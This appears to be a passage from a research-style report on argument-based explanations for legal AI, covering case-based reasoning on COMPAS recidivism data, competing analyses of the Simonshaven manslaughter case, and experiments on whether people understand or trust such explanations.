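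MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" predictions, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that always gives the same answer scores 0 by convention. AF-CBA scored .15 at best, lower than the other two methods. None of the methods did well, which suggests that these records contain little information that could help predict reoffending.

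AF-CBA's accuracy came mostly from its fallback, which was to predict the more common outcome when the program could win the game for both. This happened in 86% of cases, and in 97% with the simpler version, where the same preferences apply to everyone. Conflicting precedents like the 23-year-old man and the 49-year-old woman probably explain much of this, because a precedent that forces an outcome also lets the program win the game for that outcome.

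A defendant in that 86% should be told that past cases support either prediction and that the program chose the one that fits most people. That explanation would be honest and useful to a defence lawyer. If the defendant saw only the winning argument for the predicted outcome, they would not know that an argument for the opposite outcome had also won.

The method did better on the other three datasets, which cover university admissions, phone customers who might change provider, and terrorist incidents that might be suicide attacks. When preferences varied by group, only one outcome won in 71% to 86% of cases. For phone customers, AF-CBA's MCC was .36, between the decision tree's .31 and the random forest's .44. For admissions, it did better than both in the five tests but worse than both on the held-out records. Its 95% accuracy on terrorism means little because about 95% of incidents were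 not suicide attacks, and its MCC there was .38, compared with .80 for the decision tree.

### The few cases with one defensible outcome

Peters and colleagues also compared the models on just the COMPAS cases where a single outcome won, about 157 per test. On these, AF-CBA had an accuracy of .75 and an MCC of .43, compared with .71 and .36 for the random forest and .66 and .25 for the decision tree. The simpler version also did better than the other two models, but on only about 34 cases per test.

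This is the best evidence for the method on recidivism data, but it is limited. AF-CBA and the random forest tied at .73 accuracy on the records set aside. The comparison also favours AF-CBA because it uses the cases AF-CBA selected. The random forest might have done just as well on the 14% of defendants for whom its own predictions were most certain.

A defendant in this small group would get a more meaningful explanation, since the program had tried and failed to argue for the opposite outcome, but the prediction would still be wrong about a quarter of the time.

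Peters and colleagues suggest using AF-CBA to decide the cases where its arguments support only one outcome, and a more accurate model to decide the rest. AF-CBA could then be used to justify that model's predictions. On the COMPAS data, the other model would decide 86% of cases, and in those cases AF-CBA could also argue for the opposite of whatever the model predicted.

### How long is the explanation?

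On the COMPAS data, AF-CBA's trees of attacks and replies had 72 branches on average, and the largest had 1,093. On the other datasets, the average was between one and three. Each branch is at most three moves long.

The opponent can make only one objection that the new defendant is weaker than the cited precedent, so all the other branches must deal with counterexamples (past defendants with the opposite outcome). An average explanation would present the defendant with about 70 counterexamples and give much the same reply to each, that the precedent outweighs it once adjusted. The number of counterexamples is informative, but reading the replies would add very little.

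Peters and colleagues conclude that these trees are simpler than the decision tree, which had 1,993 endpoints on the COMPAS data and was up to 35 levels deep. But they compare the explanation of one case with an entire model. Explaining the decision tree's result for one defendant takes only that defendant's path through it, which averaged about 15 yes-or-no questions. The decision tree was also a weak baseline, because the researchers used the software's default settings and did not limit its size.

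In *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023) used 6,172 COMPAS records to test the other case-based method, in which past cases attack a default outcome. They first turned each record into yes-or-no features taken from a decision tree, such as whether the person was 21 or younger and whether they had three priors or fewer. They limited the size of their trees, and the average path was about six questions long. The method was about 66% accurate, compared with 67% to 68% for the decision tree itself. These accuracies are not directly comparable with those of Peters and colleagues, who used a different version of the data.

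Their whole models were far smaller than AF-CBA's explanations, with about 13 cases on average, and a variant had only eight. An explanation in that variant had about six steps, the same as a path through the decision tree.

The models are so small partly because Paulino-Passos and Toni removed the contradictions beforehand. Where people with the same features had different outcomes, they merged those people into one case with the majority's outcome. This raised accuracy by 15 percentage points on average. Merging also hides the contradictions from the defendant. For example, a cited "case" of a young person with few priors who reoffended may stand for a hundred people, 49 of whom did not reoffend.

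## How does argumentation deal with evidence in a criminal trial?

Unlike a recidivism score, which predicts what someone may do, a criminal trial has to establish what someone did. Researchers who model trials therefore argue from the evidence in the case, such as testimony and forensic reports, rather than from records of similar people. They have compared their methods in most detail on a manslaughter case from the Dutch village of Simonshaven. *Topics in Cognitive Science* published six analyses of the case in 2020, based on arguments, stories, probabilities or a mixture of these.

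The analysts worked from translated court documents after the proceedings had closed and did not have the complete case files. They examined how well the appeal court had justified its verdict, not whether the defendant was guilty. Prakken, Bex and Mackor (2020), in *Editors' Review and Introduction*, add that the comparison was not a controlled experiment.

### The Simonshaven case

On 11 August 2011, Jenny Lourens died violently in the woods near Simonshaven, where she had gone with her husband, Ed. Both names are fictional. The couple had marital problems and lived apart. Ed said that a man had jumped out of the bushes and knocked him unconscious, and that he woke to find Jenny dead beside him. Once he became a suspect, he used his right to remain silent.

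Ed had Jenny's blood on his shoes and shirt and gunshot residue on his hands. He had smoked three cigarettes next to her body and phoned his daughter-in-law several times, but he never called the emergency services. About forty minutes passed before he stopped a car. A court in Rotterdam convicted him of manslaughter in 2012.

Later, the police connected another man, Perry Sultan, to attacks on other women in the area. At his home they found a map marked with crosses. One cross was close to where Jenny died, and the police found a pit there. An accomplice said Perry hid in such pits. But no forensic evidence linked him to Jenny's death, and he did not look like the man Ed had described. The appeal court convicted Ed again in 2015.

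### Turning testimony into arguments

An argument scheme is a standard pattern of reasoning, such as "if a witness says that something happened, it usually happened". Each scheme comes with critical questions that point to possible exceptions. These include whether a witness has a reason to lie, whether the witness could have seen the event from where they stood, and whether an expert is an expert in the relevant field. If the answer reveals an exception, the exception becomes an undercutting attack. In the Holland Park robbery, Jan's friendship with the suspect was an exception of this kind.

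A dispute about four witnesses shows how this works. Ed said that he and Jenny set off at about 19:00 on a walk that took an hour. Bex (2020), in *The Hybrid Theory of Stories and Arguments Applied to the Simonshaven Case*, reconstructs the arguments about whether this was true:

- W: Four witnesses saw people in or near a car like Ed's between 19:30 and 20:00, so Ed and Jenny were near their car.
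- U: The trial judges could not make out such details at the scene, so the witnesses are unreliable.
- R: The witnesses gave detailed and consistent statements soon after the crime, so they are reliable.
- P: The judges stood in a different place and in different light, so their visit does not show what the witnesses could see.

U attacks W, and U and R attack each other. Without P, there are two preferred extensions, {W, R} and {U}, so the dispute is unresolved. P attacks U and nothing attacks P, so adding P leaves {W, R, P} as the only preferred extension. The court can then accept that Ed was wrong about the walk. A defence lawyer who reads these arguments can also see that P is open to challenge, because Bex's wording compares the judges' view with that of only two of the four witnesses.

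Prakken (2020), in *An Argumentation-Based Analysis of the Simonshaven Case*, explains that an opponent needs evidence of an exception to turn a critical question into an attack, and that without such evidence the court accepts the testimony by default. This keeps out groundless doubts, but it assumes that witnesses are usually right. The alternative is to ask how likely the testimony would be if the defendant were innocent, even when nothing suggests that the witness is mistaken. Prakken leaves open whether testimony in criminal cases is reliable enough to justify this default.

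### The standard of proof

In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden of proof. Prakken models this with sceptical reasoning, so the argument for guilt must belong to every preferred extension. If it belongs to only some of them, he calls it defensible, and the court must acquit because a tie is enough for the defence, as in the phone case.

The main argument for guilt is that Ed had the opportunity, the means and a motive, that several observations make sense if he was the attacker, and that there is no other plausible attacker. The defence's main counterargument is that Perry is a plausible attacker, given Ed's statement, the map and the pit. The reply is that the police found no traces of Perry and that some of the observations make no sense if Perry did it. Prakken adds arguments about which of these two deserves more weight. For example, witnesses contradicted Ed, which makes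 his account less credible, but he described an attacker before anyone knew about Perry.

When Prakken assigns no further priorities, the argument for guilt is only defensible, so the analysis does not support a conviction. He finds four combinations of priorities that would support one. All four require the court to hold that Perry's guilt would not explain observations such as Ed's strange behaviour afterwards, and to side with the prosecution on how much weight the case against Perry deserves. That weight depends largely on whether the police searched properly for another attacker and whether the witnesses who contradicted Ed are reliable.

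This identifies the points on which judges owe the defendant reasons. It doesn't show that the appeal court was wrong, since real judges have views on which arguments are stronger. According to Prakken, the court discussed the evidence at length, listed its conclusions, and then declared the charge proven without further reasoning.

In *Plausibility and Reasonable Doubt in the Simonshaven Case*, Di Bello (2019) objects that this standard may be too strict, because it is hard to imagine evidence strong enough for the argument for guilt to survive every possible way of settling the conflicts. Prakken could count only the plausible ways of settling them, but his method does not explain what "plausible" means. This is a serious difficulty because the central claim, that Perry is a plausible attacker, already contains the word.

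All-or-nothing attacks also let a small point change the status of a whole argument. If the court accepts that Perry's guilt could explain Ed's behaviour, that alone may turn an accepted argument for guilt into a defensible one. Prakken proposes allowing a weaker version of the damaged argument that uses only its surviving premises, but someone still has to judge how much weaker it is.

### Stories that explain the evidence

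Dozens of arguments about car parks, cartridges and phone records do not give a judge an overview of what happened. Research on American jurors found that people handle large amounts of evidence more easily by constructing stories. Bex's hybrid theory combines stories with arguments. A story is a chronological and causally coherent series of events that explains the observations, and arguments support or attack parts of it.

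Stories go from cause to effect, while arguments go from evidence to conclusion. In the story of Ed's guilt, he hit Jenny, which got her blood on his clothes. In the argument, a forensic report is the evidence that the blood on his clothes was hers. This distinction makes it easier to see that the defence can accept the forensic report but explain the blood differently, by claiming that Ed was lying close to Jenny when someone else hit her.

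Bex compares stories on four criteria. The examples here come from the story that an unknown man attacked the couple.

| Criterion | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential support | Evidence for parts of the story | The police recorded a bump on Ed's forehead |
| Evidential contradiction | Evidence against parts of the story | Witnesses saw people near a car like Ed's when he said he was walking |
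| Implausibility | General assumptions that conflict with the story | Robbers do not normally use so much violence |
| Incompleteness | Elements that stories of this type usually have | The robber took no valuables |

The analysis ends with more than fifty arguments and three stories, in which the killer is Ed, an unknown man or Perry. The story in which Ed is guilty does best on all four criteria. But much of the forensic evidence fits all three stories, because the blood and gunshot residue show only that Ed was near Jenny. The evidence that favours his guilt is mostly about the marriage, his earlier threats, and the similarity between his gun and the weapon.

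Bex warns that rankings like this are crude. By count, a story that rests on one conclusive DNA match has less evidence than one that rests on several vague witnesses. The best story is also not necessarily true beyond reasonable doubt. Bex writes that the arguments about the pit, the map and Perry's appearance are "by no means clearly settled".

In *A Scenario Approach to the Simonshaven Case*, Van Koppen and Mackor (2020) compare competing scenarios and keep the method informal so that lawyers can use it. They look for discriminating evidence, which one scenario explains better than another. Blood on Ed's clothes would count against the scenario in which a falling branch killed Jenny, but not against the one in which a man in the bushes did, although the exact location of the blood might. They find that Ed's guilt better explains why Jenny's injuries were so much worse than his and why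 he did not call the police immediately.

A scenario must also fit general knowledge, which can bring in prejudice. Van Koppen and Mackor cite a figure that partners or former partners kill 52% of the women killed in the Netherlands, while random attacks by men in bushes are extremely rare. The prosecutor told the trial court that Ed "might just as well have told Martians did it". After that trial, the police found a man who did attack strangers in that area. General knowledge was a fair reason to doubt Ed's story but a poor one to dismiss it.

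Scenario methods have become more popular in Dutch courts than the alternatives. Mackor and van Koppen (2021), in *The Scenario Theory about Evidence in Criminal Law*, report that their theory has been used in many complex Dutch cases, and Prakken notes that Dutch judges increasingly compare scenarios when they explain their verdicts.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

Probabilistic methods express the strength of evidence as a number. Let H be a hypothesis, such as "the defendant left this DNA", and E a piece of evidence, such as a match. In one form, Bayes' rule states:

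odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

*Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a crime on an island with 10,000 people, any of whom could have left the DNA. The test always matches the right person and matches one in 1,000 others by chance. A match is therefore 1,000 times more probable if the defendant left the DNA than if someone else did, which is a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Despite this high ratio, the probability that the defendant left the DNA is only about 9%, because about ten other islanders would also match.

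An argumentation program could easily get this wrong. Given the rule "a person whose DNA matches usually left the trace", it would accept that the defendant was the source until somebody supplied an argument about the ten others.

A Bayesian network extends the calculation to many connected hypotheses and pieces of evidence. It is a graph in which the arrows show what influences what, with a table of probabilities for each node. Fenton and colleagues built one for the Simonshaven case in about 24 hours of combined work. The probability that Ed killed Jenny changed as they added evidence:

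| Evidence added | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Ed's motive and physical capability | 21% |
| He owned that type of gun, and a witness saw a car at a pumping station where he could have dumped it | 53% |
| Forensic evidence about the gun | 93% |
| A witness saw the couple at the car when Ed said they were walking | 96% |
| The police handled the scene poorly and found no man in the bushes | 80% |
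| The evidence about Perry, and Ed's statement that a man attacked them | 46% |
| Perry did not match Ed's description | 74% |

Prakken's graph identifies the last step as a dispute but cannot show that this step raises the probability of guilt by 28 percentage points. The final probability of 74% is below the 95% that Fenton and colleagues treat as the threshold for conviction.

They tested how much their estimates mattered by changing the network's 99 independent probabilities one at a time. Only seven of these could push the probability of guilt above 95%. They call the model reasonably robust, but also report that the probability of guilt would be just over 95% if there had been only ten people in the woods. The verdict could then depend on a guess about how many people were there that evening.

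Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, argues that we learn nothing from testing one network about the different networks that other people would build. The legal scholar Christian Dahlman, who analysed the case with a simpler form of Bayes' rule, had also drawn a network, which looked very different. Dahlman judged one bundle of evidence to be five times more likely if Ed was guilty than if he was innocent. Meester asks why the number was 5 and not 2 or 25, since such differences grow quickly when one multiplies many likelihood ratios.

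Dutch courts share these doubts. According to Meester, parties have on at least five occasions submitted Bayesian calculations covering a whole case, and the courts dismissed all of them. Meester still thinks that Bayesian reasoning helps judges avoid mistakes, especially the mistake of ignoring how likely the evidence would be if the defendant were innocent. Dahlman found this mistake in the Simonshaven rulings, and Meester considers it quite possible that the court overestimated the evidence.

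Researchers also dispute whether arguments or Bayesian networks are easier to challenge. Bex uses the example of the belief that mad killers are rare. In an argument, this belief is a sentence, and anyone who disagrees can add a counterargument next to it. In a Bayesian network, it may be a low starting probability, which a critic has to find, interpret and replace, and the new number does not record the disagreement. Fenton and colleagues concede that lawyers find networks less accessible than stories, but reply that judges make such estimates anyway and that writing the number down at least allows it to be tested.

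A defendant without training could read Prakken's arguments and say which premise is false, but the arguments would not show how much that premise mattered. The network would show this, but most defendants would need an expert to find the premise in it.

### What the analysts did with Ed's silence

Verheij (2019), in *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case With and Without Probabilities*, tries to connect the approaches. He lists possible combinations of hypotheses and evidence and ranks them from most to least preferred, without needing exact probabilities. Each new piece of evidence can rule out some of the combinations. Only guilt remains at the end, but Verheij set out to reconstruct the appeal court's reasoning, so his result does not independently support the verdict.

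The analysts also treated Ed's refusal to answer questions differently:

| Analysis | Result | Role of Ed's silence |
|---|---|---|
| Prakken | The argument for guilt is only defensible | None |
| Bex | Guilt is the best of three stories | Unanswered critical questions weaken his story |
| Van Koppen and Mackor | Guilt explains more of the evidence | A silent defendant makes no predictions that later evidence could confirm |
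| Fenton and colleagues | 74% probability of guilt | None, except that there may be less defence evidence to enter |
| Verheij | Guilt is proven, as the appeal court held | It rules out the last alternative |

Bex argues that once the story of guilt was well supported and the alternatives were weak, Ed should have answered the questions about his own story. Dutch law allows judges to draw conclusions from silence, and Prakken accepts that his analysis may be stricter than the law requires. Whether to count silence against a defendant is a legal choice, and each method could accommodate either answer. A defendant who sees the model can at least tell whether their silence counted against them.

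None of these models explains the verdict in the strict sense. Prakken writes that he modelled how the court could justify its decision, not how the court reached it. The judges may have compared stories or roughly estimated probabilities and then written up their conclusion as a list of reasons.

### Combining arguments with probabilities

Several of the same researchers have tried to make Bayesian networks readable by extracting arguments from them. Another way is to build the network from stories. *Evaluating Methods for Scenario Reasoning using Bayesian Networks* (Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for doing this against a known ground truth. All the methods performed well when the scenarios covered every possibility. When the scenarios were incomplete, some methods gave the wrong probabilities, but one that treats a scenario as a combination of events still did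 well.

Real trials seldom cover every possibility. In the Simonshaven case, Dahlman considered a scenario in which another criminal attacked Ed over his criminal activities. Prakken left it out because he considered it too implausible, and Fenton and colleagues left it out because the defence had not proposed it.

Ibs and Potyka (2020), in *Explainable Automated Reasoning in Law using Probabilistic Epistemic Argumentation*, keep the argument graph and give each argument a degree of belief between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, with every connection at full weight, an attack sets an upper limit and a support sets a lower limit:

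- If A attacks B, then P(B) ≤ 1 − P(A).
- If A supports B, then P(B) ≥ P(A).

The program uses evidence against the defendant in one argument, which attacks innocence, and evidence for the defendant in another, which supports it. It models the presumption of innocence by giving innocence the highest degree of belief that the limits allow.

In one example, a driver is accused of hitting a car at a shopping centre and leaving. He says he was at home, and his girlfriend confirms it, but a security camera recorded someone who looks very like him. Before the judge assesses the evidence, belief in his innocence is 1. If the judge is at least 90% sure that the camera shows the driver, belief in the case against him is at least 0.9, so belief in his innocence is at most 0.1. The program then sets belief in his innocence to 0.1 and limits belief in the girlfriend's testimony to 0.1 as well.

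Ibs and Potyka sketch how a program could automatically turn a chain like this into an explanation of the result. The program can also detect inconsistent beliefs. A judge who is at least 70% sure that the girlfriend is telling the truth must put the probability of innocence at 70% or higher, which is inconsistent with being 90% certain about the camera. The judge has to revise one of the two beliefs, and if it is the one about the girlfriend's testimony, the defendant can ask why.

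The basic version, however, does not add up evidence. If the judge believes one incriminating witness to degree 0.6, belief in innocence is at most 0.4. A second, independent witness believed to the same degree leaves that limit at 0.4, because each witness's limit applies separately. In a Bayesian calculation, two independent statements that are each three times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if innocent would together multiply the odds of guilt by nine.

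## Do people understand explanations built from arguments?

Researchers who explain decisions with arguments mostly assume that people can follow the arguments. Experiments so far give this assumption only modest support. On short sets of arguments, people often reach the same verdict as the program, though not always for the same reasons. Doctors in a small study found simple arguments easy to follow but would not have used them with a colleague. Every kind of explanation tested raised people's trust in a mock-up of the Dutch fraud tool. None of these experiments involved defendants or suspects.

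### Why arguments are supposed to be easy to follow

Prajescu and Confalonieri argue that argumentation is the best way to explain legal AI, partly because of how courts work. A judge hears both sides before deciding, and people who receive a finished answer with no chance to reply would find the process unfair, however well the answer is explained. They also argue that the structure of an argument makes mistakes in the reasoning easier to find, and that a program can give a judge a full explanation and a layperson a simpler one.

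They contrast this with explanations that cite rules or past examples, which in their view nobody can challenge. That goes too far, because lawyers routinely challenge precedents by pointing out differences between cases, and HYPO, an early program for trade secret disputes, did the same.

Another reason to expect people to understand these explanations is that arguing comes naturally to them. Van Lente (2022), in *Everyday Argumentative Explanations for AI*, cites the view that argument is a vital form of human thinking and combines it with a review of the social sciences by the computer scientist Tim Miller. Miller found that everyday explanations are contrastive, selected and social. Someone who asks why a case is fraud usually wants to know why it is fraud rather than a late parcel. They expect only a few causes and an answer that suits what they already know. An argument graph seems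 well suited to showing this contrast because it already contains the arguments for the other outcome.

Van Lente then built a method that explains individual predictions of machine-learning models in this style. Its explanations had an average fidelity of 0.95 across four datasets and four types of model. Fidelity measures how closely an explanation matches the model's behaviour, not whether readers understand it. Van Lente also checked the explanations against Miller's three properties but did not test them on readers.

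Prajescu and Confalonieri did not test their claim on readers either, and leave such studies to future work. They acknowledge that complexity is a major concern, but reply that a complex decision naturally needs a complex explanation. Their own examples suggest that the concern is serious.

In one example, a publisher called Hero accuses a blogger, Bob, of unlawfully quoting its new book (H1). Bob answers that his use was lawful (B1), and the two claims attack each other. Bob also argues that he named the book and its author (B2), which attacks H1. Nothing in the graph attacks B2, so every preferred extension contains B2 and none can contain H1. Prajescu and Confalonieri nevertheless put H1 in the winning set and conclude that Hero wins. By Dung's definitions, neither main claim is accepted, because Hero's argument that the article discouraged people from buying the book also attacks B1 and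 survives. Their traffic accident example contains a similar mistake. They treat a set of the driver's arguments as jointly acceptable, although none of them counters the objection that the driver was speeding.

Anyone who knows the definitions can find these mistakes in a few minutes, which supports the claim that each step can be inspected. But two researchers who know the definitions misread graphs of nine arguments, and AF-CBA's explanations on the COMPAS data had 72 branches on average.

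### Four things a study can measure

"Do people understand it?" can mean several things, and researchers have tested them separately:

- **Agreement:** does a person who reads the arguments reach the same verdict as the program?
- **Comprehension:** can the person say why the program reached its verdict, or what would have changed it?
- **Trust:** does the person believe the program and follow its advice?
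- **Finding an error:** does the person notice when the program has used a wrong fact or a bad rule?

A person can do well on one of these and badly on another. The seller in the phone case may fully understand that the police found no such address, but disagree because the police looked up the wrong one. A buyer may trust the advice without reading the reasons. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to find an error, and usually has to understand the decision first. Trust can make them less likely to find one, because people who trust a program have less reason to check it.

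### Do people reach the program's verdict?

Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren (2014), in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, tested agreement with 161 people recruited online. Each person read one of eight short texts about a weather forecast, a political debate, a used car or a romance. The researchers wrote each text to match a set of formal arguments in a system that Prakken and Sartor designed for legal reasoning.

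Every topic had a basic version and an extended one. In the basic political text, a politician argues that the people of a region would be poorer after independence. A financial expert then presents a document that shows the opposite. The program ranks the expert above the politician, so it accepts the expert's claim. In the extended text, the moderator points out that newer research disputes the document. The program then accepts neither claim, and the matching answer is "I cannot determine" who is right.

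The table gives the share of participants who chose the program's verdict:

| Topic | Basic text | Extended text |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | 50% | 63% |
| Political debate | 63% | 68% |
| Used car | 68% | 52% |
| Romance | 69% | 16% |

Cerutti and colleagues conclude that people mostly agree with the formal theory. Their results support this for the basic texts, where 48 of 77 participants chose the program's verdict. For the extended texts, 40 of 84 did, making it the most common answer but not quite a majority. Guessing among the three possible answers would match the program about 33% of the time.

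In the extended romance text, 48% of participants sided with the person whom the program had originally ranked lower, and only 16% thought the matter was open. Cerutti and colleagues could not say why. The personal subject and high stakes may have affected the answers, but so may the way this text cancelled the preference, which differed from the others.

The basic texts about the weather, the car and the romance had the same logical form, yet people reasoned about them differently. Nearly half of those who read about the weather said they could not decide, and many gave reasons from outside the text. One wrote that "All weather forecasts are notoriously inaccurate". This person understood the arguments but added an undercutting attack that the program did not contain. A juror or a defendant could do the same, and might be justified.

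People can also agree with a verdict while disagreeing with the reasons for it. The program chose between the two speakers because it ranked one as more trustworthy, and participants rated their agreement with that ranking from 1 to 7. The median was 6.5 for the used car and 2 for the romance, yet almost the same share of readers, 68% and 69%, chose the program's verdict.

### Harder sets of arguments

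Real disputes contain loops and long chains, so Cramer and Guillaume (2019) used twelve frameworks with three to eight arguments each in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*. The 61 undergraduates who took part had to imagine looking for treasure on an island where some islanders lie. For example, Greg says that Hans is untrustworthy, Hans says that Irina is untrustworthy, and Irina says where a treasure is buried. This has the same form as the phone case, so Irina's argument is accepted.

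The invented island kept the students from using what they knew about weather or cars. The students saw the arguments as text and as a graph, and marked each one "accept", "reject" or "undecided". They then discussed their answers in small groups and answered again on their own. Cramer and Guillaume analysed these final answers, because people usually reason better after discussing a problem.

The students' answers matched the grounded extension 75% of the time and the preferred extensions 68% of the time. However, 48 of the 60 arguments were undecided under the grounded extension, so a student could have matched it 80% of the time by marking every argument "undecided" without reading any.

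Cramer and Guillaume noticed this too. They set aside 12 students who often contradicted themselves, for example by accepting both an argument and one that it attacked. Of the other 49, 22 departed from the grounded result only when they contradicted themselves in this way, and they may have chosen "undecided" whenever they saw a reason for doubt. The remaining 27 reasoned further. CF2, another evaluation method, predicted their answers best, at 80%, compared with 73% for the grounded extension.

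CF2 treats loops differently. Suppose three islanders stand in a circle, each accusing the next of lying, and all three say that Irina is lying. The grounded and preferred extensions leave everyone undecided, because nobody in the circle can defend themselves. Under CF2, there is one case for believing each of the three. Irina is a liar in every case, so CF2 rejects her argument, which many people would find sensible.

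This is awkward for legal tools that use the grounded extension, such as the Dutch fraud tool. A court may have good reason to be more cautious than ordinary people, so the mismatch does not show that the grounded extension is wrong. But some readers will think a conclusion is clearly established when the program leaves it open. They will not learn why from the graph alone, because the caution comes from the method of evaluation and not from any argument in the graph.

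### Which arguments do people choose when they explain?

An explanation should also leave things out. For her Utrecht master's thesis, *Relevant Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study*, Scheffers (2023) asked 127 participants to read scenarios and choose arguments to explain why another argument was accepted. Their choices seemed to fit formal definitions of relevance. They preferred short explanations made up of direct defenders, which are arguments that attack an attacker of the argument being explained. In the phone case, the failed address check (C) is a direct defender of the fraud argument (A).

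A conference paper on the same question, *Related Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study* (2024), tested two definitions that require the arguments in an explanation to be connected by a path of attacks. The researchers found both "cognitively plausible" after comparing them with participants' choices. This supports Borg and Bex's approach to shortening explanations, but Scheffers cautions that the difficulty of the task may have affected her results. People may pick the nearest defender because it is the best explanation, or because tracing the graph further is tiring.

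The participants also gave explanations rather than receiving them. Suppose the seller objects that the police searched the wrong street, and the police answer with a log showing that they searched the right one. The log defends C, so it defends A only indirectly. An explanation that uses only direct defenders would mention the failed address check and leave out the log. That short answer suits a curious outsider, but the seller needs the log, because a mistake in it could reverse the result.

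### Do readers find the explanations comprehensible?

*A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025) asked readers directly, but in medicine rather than law. Eight physicians from two German hospitals studied ten real cases of patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible diagnoses were an epileptic seizure, fainting, and a seizure with a psychological cause. The physicians made and briefly explained their own diagnosis, then rated three explanations for the diagnosis that a computer model had produced.

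The researchers built the explanations from templates:

- **Attribution:** because the patient has these two features, this diagnosis is most likely.
- **Counterfactual:** if two features had been different, another diagnosis would be most likely.
- **Exclusion:** because of these two features, the other diagnosis can be ruled out.

The counterfactual and exclusion explanations covered both alternative diagnoses. Physicians rated each explanation from 1 to 5. The median rating for comprehensibility was above 3 for all three types, and attribution, the simplest, did best. Ratings for completeness were lower. When Liedeker and colleagues asked whether the physicians would use a similar explanation with a colleague, most gave all three low scores.

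In interviews afterwards, the physicians said that nobody had told them how reliable the explanations were or how certain the model was of its diagnosis. They also disliked getting the same three types of argument for easy and hard cases alike. When explaining diagnoses themselves, they often said that a case was typical of a diagnosis or that nothing pointed to another one. The exclusion template ruled out alternatives in much the same way, yet they rated it poorly. Liedeker and colleagues suggest that its wording was not specific enough to the patient.

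The study measured how comprehensible the physicians thought the explanations were. It did not ask them to predict what the model would do with a different patient, which would have been a stricter test. People often overestimate how well they understand complex systems, a bias that psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. The physicians were also experts in this type of diagnosis, and in eight of the ten cases they were all correct. They could judge an argument about fainting by what they already knew, whereas a defendant usually can't judge an argument about a risk score that way.

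The explanations were also much simpler than others in this field. Each consisted of premises and a conclusion, with no counterarguments, attacks or replies. We can learn something from the result about short reasons in plain language, but little about argument graphs.

### Trust in the Dutch fraud tool

The largest experiments came out of ALGOPOL, a research project on algorithms in the police, and used a mock-up of the Dutch police's fraud tool. The first experiment was meant to find out how the police could strengthen citizens' trust in the tool, according to ALGOPOL's *Research into Value-Sensitive and Transparent Algorithmization in the Police* (2021).

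*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two survey experiments with representative samples. In the first, 717 people filed a fraud report through the mock-up and then received a recommendation. Some also got a procedural explanation of how the tool reaches its recommendations, a rationale giving the reasons for their particular recommendation, or both. The participants then decided whether to file an official report.

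Any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, in *Trust in algorithmic recommendations*, describe the increase as major and the differences between the types of explanation as limited. The second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested an explanation that also told people what they could do to get the result they wanted. For example, the fraud tool might tell someone to wait a few days and then report again. Adding this advice had a further effect on trust, which Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues call "limited but real".

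The researchers suggest that people may trust the tool more when they see that the government has tried to explain, whatever the explanation contains. If so, the gain in trust is very weak evidence that people understand the explanation. A procedural explanation contains nothing about the buyer's own case, so the buyer cannot use it to judge whether the recommendation is correct. If it raises trust about as much as the actual reasons do, people are not responding mainly to the quality of the reasons.

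It may be reasonable for people to trust a tool a little more when they learn that it follows police rules and does not guess. Trusting it also benefits most users if its advice is usually correct. But everyone in the first experiment got the same recommendation, so the experiment could not show whether people trust good advice more than bad advice.

The difference matters because the tool's advice can be wrong. Borg and Bex's simplified fraud rules can fail to find fraud when a buyer who received nothing answers that the product does not seem fake. An explanation might then persuade the buyer to drop a valid complaint by raising their trust, and the experiments count increased trust as success.

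### Police officers trust their own judgement

Police officers reacted differently. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) sent an online experiment to about 400 Dutch officers, and 124 completed enough of it to be included. These officers read about a burglary, a robbery at a cash machine and a stabbing, and had to choose which of two places to go to to help close off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one the police were developing, recommended one of the two.

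The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place an experienced officer would choose. The system sometimes recommended that place and sometimes the other one, and gave a reason in only some of the cases. For the robbery, the reason for one place was that robbers often flee by the highway. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. Over 294 answers, the averages were:

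| The recommendation | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Went against officers' usual judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Matched officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted recommendations more when they matched their own judgement (p = .003). Giving a reason had no significant effect on trust (p = .328), although officers did notice the reasons, rating recommendations that included one as more detailed. Selten and colleagues say a larger study might detect a small effect, but doubt that the effect would matter much in practice.

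The reason about the highway is a one-sided argument built on a defeasible rule. An officer who knew that the highway was closed that night would have a good counterargument but had no way to enter it into the system. Prajescu and Confalonieri could fairly object that the experiment tested static reasons, while the advantage they claim for argumentation is that people can argue back. No experiment described here let its participants do so.

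Selten and colleagues say that officers who rely on their own judgement may correct a faulty system, but will probably not correct it when it shares their mistakes or prejudices. The experiment could not show which happened, because neither place was the right answer and the researchers had only established which one officers would expect.

### Can people tell when the advice is wrong?

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, came closest to testing whether people can find an error. Their system recommended areas for police patrols, and they deliberately made it wrong half the time. They tested it with 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people without police experience, recruited online.

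In each of eight rounds, a participant read investigation notes and chose an area. The system then recommended one, and the participant made a final choice. People saw no explanation, a text explanation, a visual explanation, or both. The text gave the system's confidence, each main factor's percentage contribution, and a similar past case. Participants gained ten points for a correct choice and lost ten for a wrong one.

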